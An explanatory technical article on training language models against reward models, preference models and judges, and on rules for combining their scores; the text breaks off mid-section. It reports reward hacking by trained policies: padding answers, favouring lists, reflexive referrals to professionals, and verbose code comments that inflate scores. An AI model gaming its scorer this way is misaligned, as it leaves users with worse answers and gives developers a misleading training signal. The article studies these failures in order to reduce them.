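# Combining reward models, preference models and judges in instruction tuning of open-weight language models, and the risk of over-optimisation

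## The three kinds of scorer and how a model is trained against them

A base language model has learned to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, so it can only continue a text. Instruction tuning trains it to answer requests. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes its parameters, which lets anyone with enough computing power download it and do the instruction tuning themselves.

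Since OpenAI described its InstructGPT model in 2022, much instruction tuning has relied on learned scorers, which are models that estimate how good an answer is. A second model can then train on these estimates without a person reading every answer. The common kinds of scorer are reward models, preference models and judges, and developers often combine them. Each only approximates what people want, so heavy training against it can raise the scores without improving the answers.

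### From continuing a text to answering a request

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses an example to show the starting point for instruction tuning. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a law on internet gambling and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

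Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the basic behaviour of answering questions. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue next-token prediction on this data alone, usually computing the loss only on the answer tokens. Because each example contains only one answer to copy, the data do not show which of two passable answers people would prefer, or what a model should avoid.

Preference data fill that gap. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), an open recipe for this kind of training, gives the usual reason for collecting choices instead of scores, which is that people find it easier to choose between two answers than to put an absolute number on one. Some projects collect rankings and split them into pairs. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking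 of nine yields 36 pairs.

Collecting human choices is expensive. Lambert mentions data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, which open projects can rarely afford, and most of the popular open data sets instead record the choices of a stronger language model. UltraFeedback was the first prominent data set of this kind. A scorer trained on it approximates the choices of another model, which only approximate people's choices.

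Once trained, the scorer can grade answers that no rater has seen. The model being trained, called the policy, generates answers to a large set of prompts. The scorer grades them, and an optimiser changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

### Reward models

A reward model takes one prompt and one answer and returns one number. Developers usually build it from an instruction-tuned model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next token, with a small linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into that number.

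No rater ever supplied such a score, so training has to recover it from the choices. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that the difference between two strengths fixes how often one answer wins:

P(answer 1 wins) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers and r is the score. Suppose the reward model gives 2.4 to one answer and 1.4 to the other. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters would choose the first answer 73 times in 100. A difference of 3 would give 95 in 100. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's actual choice:

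loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the answer that scored 2.4, and 1.31 if the rater chose the other one. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually reverses their order. Developers commonly go through the data only once because reward models overfit quickly.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.4 and 101.4 give the same loss as 2.4 and 1.4, so a single score has no meaning on its own. Both answers in a training pair also belong to the same prompt, so the loss does not tie the scores for one prompt to those for another. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, call the objective underconstrained for this reason, and note that earlier systems subtracted the score of a reference answer to the same prompt and trained on the difference.

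### Preference models

A preference model takes a prompt and two answers together and returns the probability that the first is better. (Usage is loose here: Lambert, among others, sometimes gives the same name to the one-answer reward model.)

Dong and colleagues built their preference model without adding a new layer. They wrote each comparison as a text containing the prompt, an answer labelled A and an answer labelled B, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to continue that text with the letter of the better answer. To score a pair, they take the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters as the next token and compute p_A / (p_A + p_B). If A gets 0.60, B gets 0.20 and irrelevant tokens get the remaining 0.20, the result is 0.75. Reading letters is convenient but not required. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, also tested a network that takes in both answers and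 outputs one number, which the σ function turns into a probability.

When two answers are put into one text, the model's output may depend on which comes first. This is called position bias or order bias, and reward models do not have it. Dong and colleagues randomised the order in their training data, so that the letter A carried no information about quality. A developer can also run every comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and average the results. If an answer gets 0.75 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, the average is 0.575, which is close to a tie rather than the clear win suggested by the first score.

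Preference models also need more passes to rank answers. A reward model can rank eight answers in eight passes, while a preference model that compares every pair needs 28, or 56 if it compares each pair in both orders. Dong and colleagues went back to a reward model for the ranking step of their training loop, partly for this reason and partly because it is easier to subtract a length penalty from a score than from a comparison.

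### Judges

A judge is a language model that follows instructions to assess answers. The developer writes the instructions, adds the prompt and one or more answers, and reads the grade or verdict from the model's output. Under well-known instructions from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, the judge must compare two answers impartially on points such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, disregard their order and length, and give its verdict as A, B or a tie.

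A pairwise judge compares two answers and, like a preference model, is open to position bias. A pointwise judge avoids this bias because it grades one answer at a time. Either can work with or without reasoning. A non-reasoning judge gives its verdict at once, and the developer can read off the probabilities of the answer tokens. A reasoning judge writes an assessment before its verdict, which takes far more computation but can make the verdict much more accurate. When Mahan and colleagues prompted an untrained Llama 3.1 8B for a bare verdict, it agreed with the labels in UltraFeedback 52.25% of the time, barely better than guessing. With reasoning first and a majority vote over 32 samples, it agreed 67.75% of the time.

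They also trained judges on preference pairs. In one example, a user asks for the names of two species that live in the ocean. The first answer is "Dolphin and shark." The second lists sharks, whales and dolphins in a full sentence. The untrained judge's assessment described the second list as more comprehensive. The trained judge's assessment noted that the user had asked for two, and the judge chose the short answer. A written assessment gives a person something to check, which is one reason Ye and colleagues have their judge return its rationale and verdict in separate fields. Judges and preference models are not sharply distinct. A non-reasoning judge trained on labelled pairs is nearly the same as the preference model of Dong and colleagues, with a longer instruction in front.

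A pointwise judge's expected grade gives a finer training signal than the single grade it writes. In *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2025) have the judge write a critique of an answer, then ask whether the answer is good and take the probability of "Yes" as the score. This probability is the expected grade if "Yes" counts as 1 and everything else as 0. Because critiques vary between samples, the method averages the probability over several of them. For example, critiques that lead to probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 give a score of 0.7.

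The score on a five-point scale is likewise the sum of each grade multiplied by its probability. A judge that puts 0.1 on grade 3, 0.6 on grade 4 and 0.3 on grade 5 gives a score of 4.2. If it puts 0.3 on grade 3, 0.6 on grade 4 and 0.1 on grade 5 for another answer, the score is 3.8. The judge would most likely write a grade of 4 in both cases, which would hide the difference.

### What each scorer can express

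A reward model gives each answer to a prompt a single score, so if A scores above B and B above C, A must also score above C. The strength of the preference for A over C follows from the other two. If each gap is one point, A beats B 73% of the time and C 88% of the time. Human raters may not be this consistent. They might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for brevity and C to A for tone.

A preference model can represent such a cycle, with a probability of 0.6 for each preference, because it doesn't require the three comparisons to be consistent with one another. Mahan and colleagues describe it as strictly more general than Bradley-Terry, since it doesn't assume that each answer has its own score. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that Bradley-Terry may not fully capture human preference, but use it as an approximation that has worked well in practice. A pointwise judge is like a reward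 model in this respect, because once every answer has a fixed expected grade, the ranking by those grades is always consistent.

A developer can change a judge's standard by editing its prompt. To favour shorter answers, for example, the developer can add a sentence to the prompt and use the new judge the same day, whereas a reward model needs different preference pairs and another round of training. A reward model also picks up any regularities in its preference pairs. Ye and colleagues warn that if the preferred answers are mostly the longer ones, the model will tend to favour verbosity. Instructing a judge to avoid a bias doesn't guarantee that it will. The MT-Bench prompt includes an instruction to avoid position bias, yet Feng and colleagues still name order bias as a key drawback of pairwise generative scorers.

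### Training the policy against a score

The usual objective rewards a high score and charges for distance from the starting model:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the model before this stage (normally the supervised fine-tuned model), and KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of π₀. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

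The exact solution to this objective is a policy that multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales, although nobody can compute it directly for a language model. Suppose two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by one point. With β at 1, the ideal policy gives the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, the value Dong and colleagues used in their runs, it gives that answer about 22,000 times as often. Under Bradley-Terry, the same one-point gap meant that raters chose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Real training stops well short of the ideal policy but moves towards it, and it amplifies a small error in the score just as it amplifies a real difference in quality.

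In best-of-n, the developer samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's parameters. This moves the distribution of answers only a little, by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 for eight samples. Reinforcement learning can move it much further. Dong and colleagues cite an Anthropic run in which answers became on average more than e^25 times as likely as under the starting model.

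Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids both the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop. Its inventors turned the exact solution round, so that the policy itself implies a score for each answer: β times the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. They put this implied score into the Bradley-Terry loss and trained on preference pairs directly:

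loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)))

The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so both answers can become less likely during training as long as the rejected one does so faster. Lambert mentions this as one possible reason why plain DPO sometimes does worse than methods that sample from the current policy.

Basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, often with answers from other models. Iterative DPO brings back a scorer to make new pairs. In Dong and colleagues' version, the current policy generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, the best and worst become a new pair, and DPO runs again on all the pairs so far. They did this for three rounds of 20,000 prompts.

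Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, is a reinforcement-learning method. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward counts only relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on the size of each step and usually a KL penalty. Scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Subtracting the mean suits a reward model because it removes the arbitrary constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined. But dividing by the standard deviation means that scores of 3.99, 4.00, 4.00 and 4.01 give exactly the same advantages, so small differences that may be only noise in the scorer affect the policy as much as large ones. Lambert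 describes a variant that omits the division.

DPO and GRPO can both use any of the three kinds of scorer, but GRPO needs comparisons converted into a reward for each answer.

### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

Over-optimisation is the part of a training run after higher scores stop meaning better answers. Reward hacking is a way of earning the score in which the policy exploits an error in the scorer instead of improving the answer. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably.

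Dong and colleagues measured the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt. It averaged 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, an earlier open reward model, and 0.06 for their own. Suppose a policy trains against a scorer that favours longer answers. At first its answers grow because they now include a step that was missing or a useful example, so they are better and should score higher. Later the policy starts to restate the question and repeat its main point at the end, and the score still rises even though these additions don't improve the answer.

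Each padded answer is a case of reward hacking, but the run as a whole is not yet over-optimised, because padding on some prompts can accompany real gains on others. The run becomes over-optimised when the average quality of its answers stops rising with the score, which may happen much later. This may also happen without any recognisable trick, through many small scoring errors that add up.

Both differ from overfitting. An overfitted policy does well on its training prompts and badly on new ones, by the same measure. With over-optimisation, as Lambert explains, the policy has become better at earning the score, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality. Testing on new prompts will not reveal this if the same scorer grades the answers, so a developer needs a second measure of quality that was not used in training.

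## Rules for combining the scores

A reward model, a preference model and a judge each give an imperfect measure of the same answers. Combining them can help if they make different mistakes, for instance if the judge penalises padding that the reward model overrates. Whether this correction affects the policy depends on the stage at which the scores are combined and the formula used.

### Where scorers can meet

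Scores can be combined as early as the training of a single scorer. *IRPM* (2026) describes a way to train a pointwise judge, which grades one answer at a time, from pairwise data. For each preference pair, the method samples several assessments of the chosen answer and several of the rejected one, then compares the two groups to produce the training signal. The trained judge needs no more compute to run than any other pointwise judge.

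Merging this early makes the balance hard to change later. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) describe a 2022 project that trained one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. This led to reward hacking on harmlessness, which the project had to work around by changing the proportion of helpfulness data. With two separate reward models, a developer could have adjusted a weight instead.

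Reinforcement learning can combine the scores later, when computing the reward for each answer. Separate scorers each assess every answer the policy samples, and a formula turns the results into one number. Most of the rules below apply at this stage.

DPO trains on pairs of answers, so scores from several models can be combined when the pairs are labelled. Wang and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each property, ranking sampled answers by a combined score and drawing the pairs from that ranking. A second scorer can also filter out doubtful pairs. *Nanbeige 4.1-3B* (2026), a report on a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Boss Zhipin, describes using such a filter to train its preference model. The developers paired answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one and kept the pairs whose labels were consistent with a checklist.

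Finally, a developer can use the scorers one after another. The Nanbeige developers ran reinforcement learning first against a reward model and then against the pairwise scorer. This avoids having to put the scores on a common scale. But in each stage no other scorer offsets the current scorer's errors, and the second stage can undo part of what the first achieved.

### From comparisons to a reward for each answer

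To turn a preference model's comparisons into rewards, a developer can use the group of answers that GRPO samples for each prompt. The preference model compares them with each other, and each answer's average win rate becomes its reward. For a group of n answers:

win rate of answer i = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ P(i beats j), summed over the other answers j

In a constructed example, one prompt has three answers. A is correct but padded, B is correct and concise, and C is weak. The preference model assigns a probability of 0.6 to B beating A, 0.7 to A beating C and 0.9 to B beating C. A's win rate is the average of its probabilities of beating B (0.4) and C (0.7), which is 0.55. B's win rate is 0.75 and C's is 0.20.

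*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts whole wins instead. A judge scores both answers in both orders, and the answer with the higher total wins. If the judge had the same preferences as the preference model above, B would get 1, A 0.5 and C 0, so a narrow win would count the same as a clear one. The method uses comparisons because pointwise grades bunch together as a policy improves, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. The judge's random variation is then about as large as the real differences, and GRPO magnifies both when it divides by the standard deviation.

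A win rate measures an answer only against its own group. The three win rates above have a mean of 0.5, as they would for three excellent answers or three terrible ones. The average reward therefore stays flat even when the policy gets much better, and *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns against using such a curve to decide when training has converged. The policy still changes, and *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that GRPO even amplifies this kind of reward by a factor of n/(n − 1), although it cannot alter the expected total. Training favours answers that beat the policy's other current answers, and a fault that all of them share lowers none of their win rates.

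The alternative is to compare every answer with a reference answer. The reward is then the probability of beating the reference, or 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, as in the Nanbeige model's pairwise stage. With a fixed reference, the average reward can rise as the policy improves. Choosing the reference is difficult. If C were the reference in the example, A would get 0.7 and B 0.9, but with win-or-loss rewards both would get 1, and GRPO could not separate them. A reference that is too strong causes the same problem, because every answer loses and gets 0.

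### The cost of comparing

The number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, grows much faster than the group size n. Going from eight answers to sixteen raises it from 28 to 120, or to 240 comparisons if each pair is judged in both orders, while a pointwise scorer's work only doubles. Training may use tens of thousands of prompts, and a reasoning judge generates text for every comparison, so the number of comparisons can determine whether a method is practical.

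The scheme that needs the least compute uses one of the group's sampled answers as the reference. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in picking this answer at random and comparing each of the others with it, which takes seven comparisons for a group of eight. The scheme does not compare the other answers with one another, so it can miss small differences between them.

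A knockout tournament also takes seven matches for eight answers. Without seeding, the two best answers may meet in the first round, and one of them is then eliminated alongside the weakest. Zhang and colleagues seed the draw to prevent this. The policy writes one of the eight answers by always taking the most probable next token, and the judge compares each of the others with it. The results give a provisional ranking, and the bracket pairs the strongest answers with the weakest. Seeding and the bracket take seven comparisons each, and the total of 14 is half the number needed to compare every pair. Zhang and colleagues report that this gives a nearly equivalent estimate of the advantages.

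Yang and colleagues instead repeat the knockout with a new random draw each time and add up the wins. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write long research reports and scored the results on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark for such reports. The figures after the first pass through the training data were:

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time (hours) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
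| Pointwise grades (average of five variants) | 8 | 11.5 | 38.98 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.25 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 | 42.40 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.28 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.33 |

Comparisons look well worth the extra computation here, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the drop of six points between three and four knockouts is hard to explain except as noise or instability. After the second pass, the best pointwise variant scored 50.71 and the win rate over all pairs scored 50.57, so the win rate no longer had an advantage, though the best tournaments still led with about 55. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the judge in both training and evaluation, so part of any gain may come from fitting that judge's particular preferences.

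### Weighted sums

Once every scorer supplies a number for each answer, the obvious rule is to add them up. In the three-answer example, suppose the reward model and the judge both like A best:

| | A (padded) | B (concise) | C (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Judge grade | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Win rate | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Raw sum | 10.55 | 9.15 | 3.80 |
| Mean of standardised scores | 0.73 | 0.63 | −1.36 |
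| Minimum of standardised scores | 0.22 | 0.39 | −1.37 |

A has the higher raw sum because the judge's scale dominates. The judge's grades run to 10 and the preference model's win rates only to 1, so the judge's preference for A counts for a full point, while the preference model's preference for B counts for 0.2. In a numerical example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), the variance of one large-scale reward makes up about 91% of the variance of the summed reward.

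Developers therefore usually standardise each scorer's outputs over the group first, as GRPO does with a single reward, and then apply the weights:

R(y) = Σ wₖ · zₖ(y), with zₖ(y) = (rₖ(y) − meanₖ) / stdₖ

The order in which rewards are added and standardised matters. Plain GRPO adds the rewards and then standardises the total, which *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows can erase information. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two answers, one of which earns nothing. The other answer gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. Standardising each reward separately before adding them makes the advantage for earning both twice as large as for earning one. In tool-use tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this change raised average accuracy from 30.18% to 32.81% over five runs. The rewards in those tests were fixed rules that checked format and correctness,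 so the result concerns the arithmetic of adding rewards and provides little evidence about errors in learned scorers.

Standardising lets a scorer that barely distinguishes the answers count as much as the others, and in the example B still loses. The standardised scores for A, B and C are 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37 from both the reward model and the judge, and 0.22, 1.10 and −1.32 from the preference model. With equal weights, A wins by 0.73 to 0.63 because the average counts the same scores twice. If the reward model and the judge together counted as one scorer, B would win by about 0.75 to 0.60. Such duplication can easily arise in practice, for example when a reward model is trained on preference data that a similar judge labelled, and the agreement between the two then looks like confirmation but adds no evidence.

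When several rewards share variation, a plain sum counts it once for each of them. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) analyse this double counting for any number of rewards in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*. In their four-reward tool-use setting, correlation between rewards accounted for 57% of the variance of the plain sum. They propose whitening the standardised scores, which removes the correlation between them, before applying the weights.

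Whitening can backfire when two rewards are strongly correlated. If their weights are a and b, the reward with the smaller weight gets a negative effective weight once the correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). Training then pushes the policy to lower a reward that the developer wanted to raise. For weights of 1.0 and 0.3, the limit is 0.55. This happened in a mathematics run with two almost identical rewards, where the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Even where whitening worked as intended, its benefit was doubtful. With three or four rewards, it produced a higher training reward than the method of Liu and colleagues in all ten paired runs, but accuracy on held-out tasks was slightly lower. Those runs also changed how the scores were standardised, so the higher reward cannot be attributed to whitening alone.

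Another option is to tune the weights on prompts whose answers can be checked. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) collect a small set of such prompts, for instance mathematics problems with known solutions, and adjust the weights until the combined score selects good answers on that set. A scorer that tends to rate worse answers higher can end up with a negative weight, and one that mostly repeats another adds little. They use the combined score to select among finished answers, without training the policy. The method needs trustworthy checks for at least some prompts, and those are hardest to find for open-ended requests.

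### The minimum and the gate

In a sum, a very high score from one scorer can make up for a low one from another. The minimum rules this out by giving each answer its worst standardised score:

R(y) = min over k of zₖ(y)

A's lowest score in the example is 0.22, from the preference model, and B's is 0.39, from the reward model and the judge. Taking the minimum therefore selects B, and the duplicate vote makes no difference because adding a copy of a score never changes the lowest one. Under this rule, a policy gets a high reward only when all its scores are high, which should make it harder to exploit a weakness that only one scorer has. Later sections cover the experiments that test this.

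The rule uses the lowest score whether or not that score is right. If A's extra length had been a safety warning that the user needed, the preference model would have been mistaken and the rule would still have selected B. The rule also discards most of the information in the scores, since a change in any score except the lowest has no effect on the reward. A single noisy scorer can therefore lower the reward for an answer that the others correctly rate highly. If all the scorers overrate padding, the minimum will overrate it too.

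A gate treats the scorers unequally. One score counts only if another passes a threshold t:

R(y) = r₁(y) if r₂(y) ≥ t, otherwise 0

Suppose the judge's grade counts only for answers with a win rate of at least 0.6. Then B gets 7 and the other two get 0. If the threshold is 0.5, A also passes and wins by 8 to 7. Giving 0 to answers that fail raises their scores if the original scores are negative. If the gate applied to the reward model's score instead, C would fail and its score would rise from −0.4 to 0. A developer can avoid this by shifting the scores so that they are never negative.

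Liu and colleagues compared lowering a reward's weight with gating it. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, an open-weight reasoning model, on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and the model quickly maximised it at the expense of correctness. Cutting its weight to a half hardly changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. To put correctness first, they then added a gate that gave the length reward only to correct answers. With their own method of standardising the rewards, the gate raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

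That gate was reliable because it checked the answer against a known solution. The Nanbeige model's code training similarly adds a reward for efficiency only when a program passes every test, and Jia and colleagues use checks on things such as word count either to block a reward or to add to it. A learned scorer makes a less reliable gate, because the policy can gain the full gated reward by exploiting the scorer's errors just enough to clear the threshold.

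The same idea works on training pairs. A filter that keeps a pair only if all three scorers agree on the winner would drop A against B in the example and keep the two pairs with C. This would keep DPO from training the policy to pad its responses, but it would also remove the only pair that could have taught the policy to be concise.

### Adding log-sigmoid scores

In 2024, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues proposed a sum that punishes one bad score much more than an ordinary sum does. They wanted a policy to be helpful and harmless at once, with a separate Bradley-Terry reward model for each property. For every property k they choose a reference score for the prompt and call an answer good if it would beat an answer with that score. The combined reward is:

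R(x, y) = Σ log σ(rₖ(x, y) − rₖ,ref(x))

Under Bradley-Terry, each σ term is the probability that the answer is good on that property. If the properties are independent, the sum of the logarithms of these terms is the log-probability that the answer is good on all of them, so the sum behaves like a logical AND. With β at 1 in the usual training objective, the ideal policy weights each answer's starting probability by that joint probability.

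In the paper's example, one answer has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Adding the raw Bradley-Terry scores gives both answers the same total. Multiplying the chances gives 0.81 and about 0.45, and the ideal policy raises the probability of the balanced answer by a factor 1.8 times as large as for the lopsided one.

The logarithm of σ also flattens out once an answer is clearly better than the reference. Raising the probability of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 makes an answer about ten times as likely under raw scores, but only 1.01 times as likely under the new rule. Reward models are poor at distinguishing two such answers, so the rule removes much of the incentive to exploit their errors at high scores.

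For the experiments, they trained two reward models of 220 million parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median answer on both properties. The new rule won more often than the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores, both in best-of-n with up to 191 samples and in reinforcement learning. It led even when the policy had moved little from its starting point, which they attributed mainly to the AND effect. The lead grew at high KL divergence, where the raw sum led to reward hacking.

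Separate runs on one property at a time showed two of the ways policies exploited the raw scores. Policies trained for helpfulness tended to answer in lists, and those trained for harmlessness tended to tell users to see a therapist, doctor or other professional. The new rule substantially reduced both patterns. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it could share their errors. A prompted PaLM 2 model, used as a second judge in the single-property tests, also favoured policies trained on the transformed scores.

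The reference score was essential, since applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero gave worse results than using raw scores. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid left the results unchanged. A low reference for one property makes that property easy to satisfy and shifts the optimisation pressure to the others, so the references also take the place of weights.

In the three-answer example, the choice of reference changes which answer wins. This calculation leaves out the judge, whose grades are not on the Bradley-Terry scale. With C as the reference, A has probabilities of 0.92 from the reward model and 0.7 from the preference model, giving a product of 0.64. B has 0.86 and 0.9, giving 0.77, and wins. With B as the reference, A narrowly wins with 0.65 times 0.4, or 0.26, against B's 0.5 times 0.5, or 0.25. Because C is a weak answer, A and B both have reward-model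 probabilities near the top of the range when compared with it, so A's higher reward score has little effect on the products.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) later dropped the logarithm for training on a single reward model. Its reward is σ(r − r_ref) averaged over several reference answers, which is the average probability of beating them. A reward model's output then has the same form as the reference-answer reward from a preference model. The reward stays between 0 and 1, whereas the log-sigmoid can fall without limit for a very bad answer. But adding these probabilities for several properties would weaken the requirement that an answer do well on all of them. An answer with 0.99 and 0.05 has a higher sum than one with 0.5 and 0.5 (1.04 against 1.00) but a much lower product (about 0.05 against 0.25).

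Wang, Nagpal and colleagues designed their rule to combine scores for different properties, and it assumes that the verdicts on those properties are independent given the prompt and answer. A reward model and a judge that both estimate overall quality don't meet that condition. If each gives an answer a 0.7 chance of being good and both are measuring the same thing, the chance that it is good by both measures is still 0.7, but the rule multiplies the two probabilities and gives 0.49.

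## Open recipes that report each training stage

The clearest test of a second scorer would be to train two policies that differ only in their scorers. That requires training twice, and open recipes usually report weaker evidence. Some give scores before and after each stage of a single run, while others compare two scorers on fixed examples and then train a policy with only one of them. These results show where a gain appeared, but it could have come from new data, longer training or a different optimiser, which were often introduced at the same point.

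### Two scorers from the same data

In 2024, Dong and colleagues trained a reward model and a preference model on the same mixture of open preference data, both starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They tested them on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the scorer prefers the better one:

| Scorer | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
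|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, prompted as a judge | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| Reward model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Preference model | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

The two trained scorers are within two points of each other except in reasoning (mathematics and programming pairs), where the preference model leads by 8.3 points. A plausible explanation is that the preference model receives both solutions together and can compare them to find where they diverge, whereas a reward model must score each solution on its own. The two scorers also differed in learning rate, batch size and how they produce their output, and any of these may have contributed.

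The preference model then played no part in training the policy. The reward model labelled every pair for iterative DPO by ranking the policy's answers. Dong and colleagues chose it because it took less compute and made a length penalty easier to add, and they considered it about as good as the preference model outside reasoning. The recipe therefore doesn't show whether the preference model's eight-point lead on RewardBench would have produced a policy that reasons better.

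The policy started from the Llama 3 8B base model, which they fine-tuned themselves. These are their results, with two variants of the iterative run in the last rows:

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 10.2 | 5.6 | 74.2 | 65.2 |
| DPO on a fixed set of pairs | 22.5 | 22.4 | 79.8 | 63.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 | 80.7 | 64.6 |
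| Iterative DPO with a length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 78.8 | 66.5 |
| Iterative DPO with UltraRM-13B as scorer | 20.7 | 24.3 | 78.9 | 63.7 |

On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a strong language model compares the answers with those of a reference model, and the AlpacaEval score is statistically corrected for length. GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming) have answers that a program can check. Iterative DPO tripled the AlpacaEval score and multiplied the Arena-Hard score by five. It also raised GSM8K by 6.5 points, but most of that gain had already come with ordinary DPO, and HumanEval hardly changed. Most of the improvement is therefore in judges' ratings. The iterative run also trained on fresh answers from the policy itself, so its lead over ordinary DPO is not due to the reward model alone.

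The length penalty subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every character, so an answer 1,000 characters longer than another must earn more than one extra point of reward to rank above it. The penalty shortened the policy's answers by 42% on average. It raised the score on one judge-based benchmark, AlpacaEval, by 6.8 points and lowered the score on another, Arena-Hard, by 7.0. Dong and colleagues suspected that Arena-Hard rewarded verbosity and needed its own length correction. Results on tests with checkable answers were also mixed, as GSM8K fell by 1.9 points and HumanEval rose by 1.9.

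When Dong and colleagues replaced their reward model with UltraRM-13B, whose scores correlate more strongly with length, the answers became 14% longer and the AlpacaEval result fell below that of ordinary DPO. Training loss was nevertheless lower with UltraRM, which they took as a sign that its preferences were more consistent and easier to learn, so the lower loss did not indicate a better reward model. They also suspected that UltraRM gives higher scores to code with many comments, which look helpful but add nothing. The two reward models differ in size, base model and training data, so length bias is only one possible explanation for the difference between the policies.

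Dong and colleagues mention higher scores than those of the model they presented, 44.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7 on Arena-Hard, but these came with a significant drop on the academic tests. They chose the presented model by human evaluation on random prompts. A rise in judges' ratings alongside a decline in checkable skills fits the pattern of over-optimisation, although long training on chat data can also erode other skills without any fault in the scorer. The ratings also depended on how the judge was configured. The same policy scored 31.3 or 37.2 on AlpacaEval 2 under different configurations, a difference equal to two thirds of iterative DPO's gain over ordinary DPO.

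An earlier project, which Dong and colleagues cite as a motivation for their own, did use a preference model to label the training pairs. Snorkel AI ran iterative DPO on a Mistral model with labels from PairRM, a pairwise scorer with only 0.4 billion parameters. The resulting model reached 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.1% for Mistral's own 7B instruction model, so a very small preference model can evidently supply a useful signal to a policy many times its size. Comparing the 26.4% with the 31.3% above doesn't show which kind of scorer is better, because the base models also differed.

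### Ratings first, then preferences

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) combined two kinds of human judgement in a single reward model. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other attributes. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The team averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped pairs with strong disagreement or no clear winner, which left 7,118 pairs.

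The same answers have both ratings and preference labels, so the data allow an unusually fair comparison of the two. Ratings and preferences overlap heavily, but each contains information that the other lacks. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

A reward model that learns from ratings minimises the squared difference between its score and the rating:

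loss = (r(x, y) − rating)²

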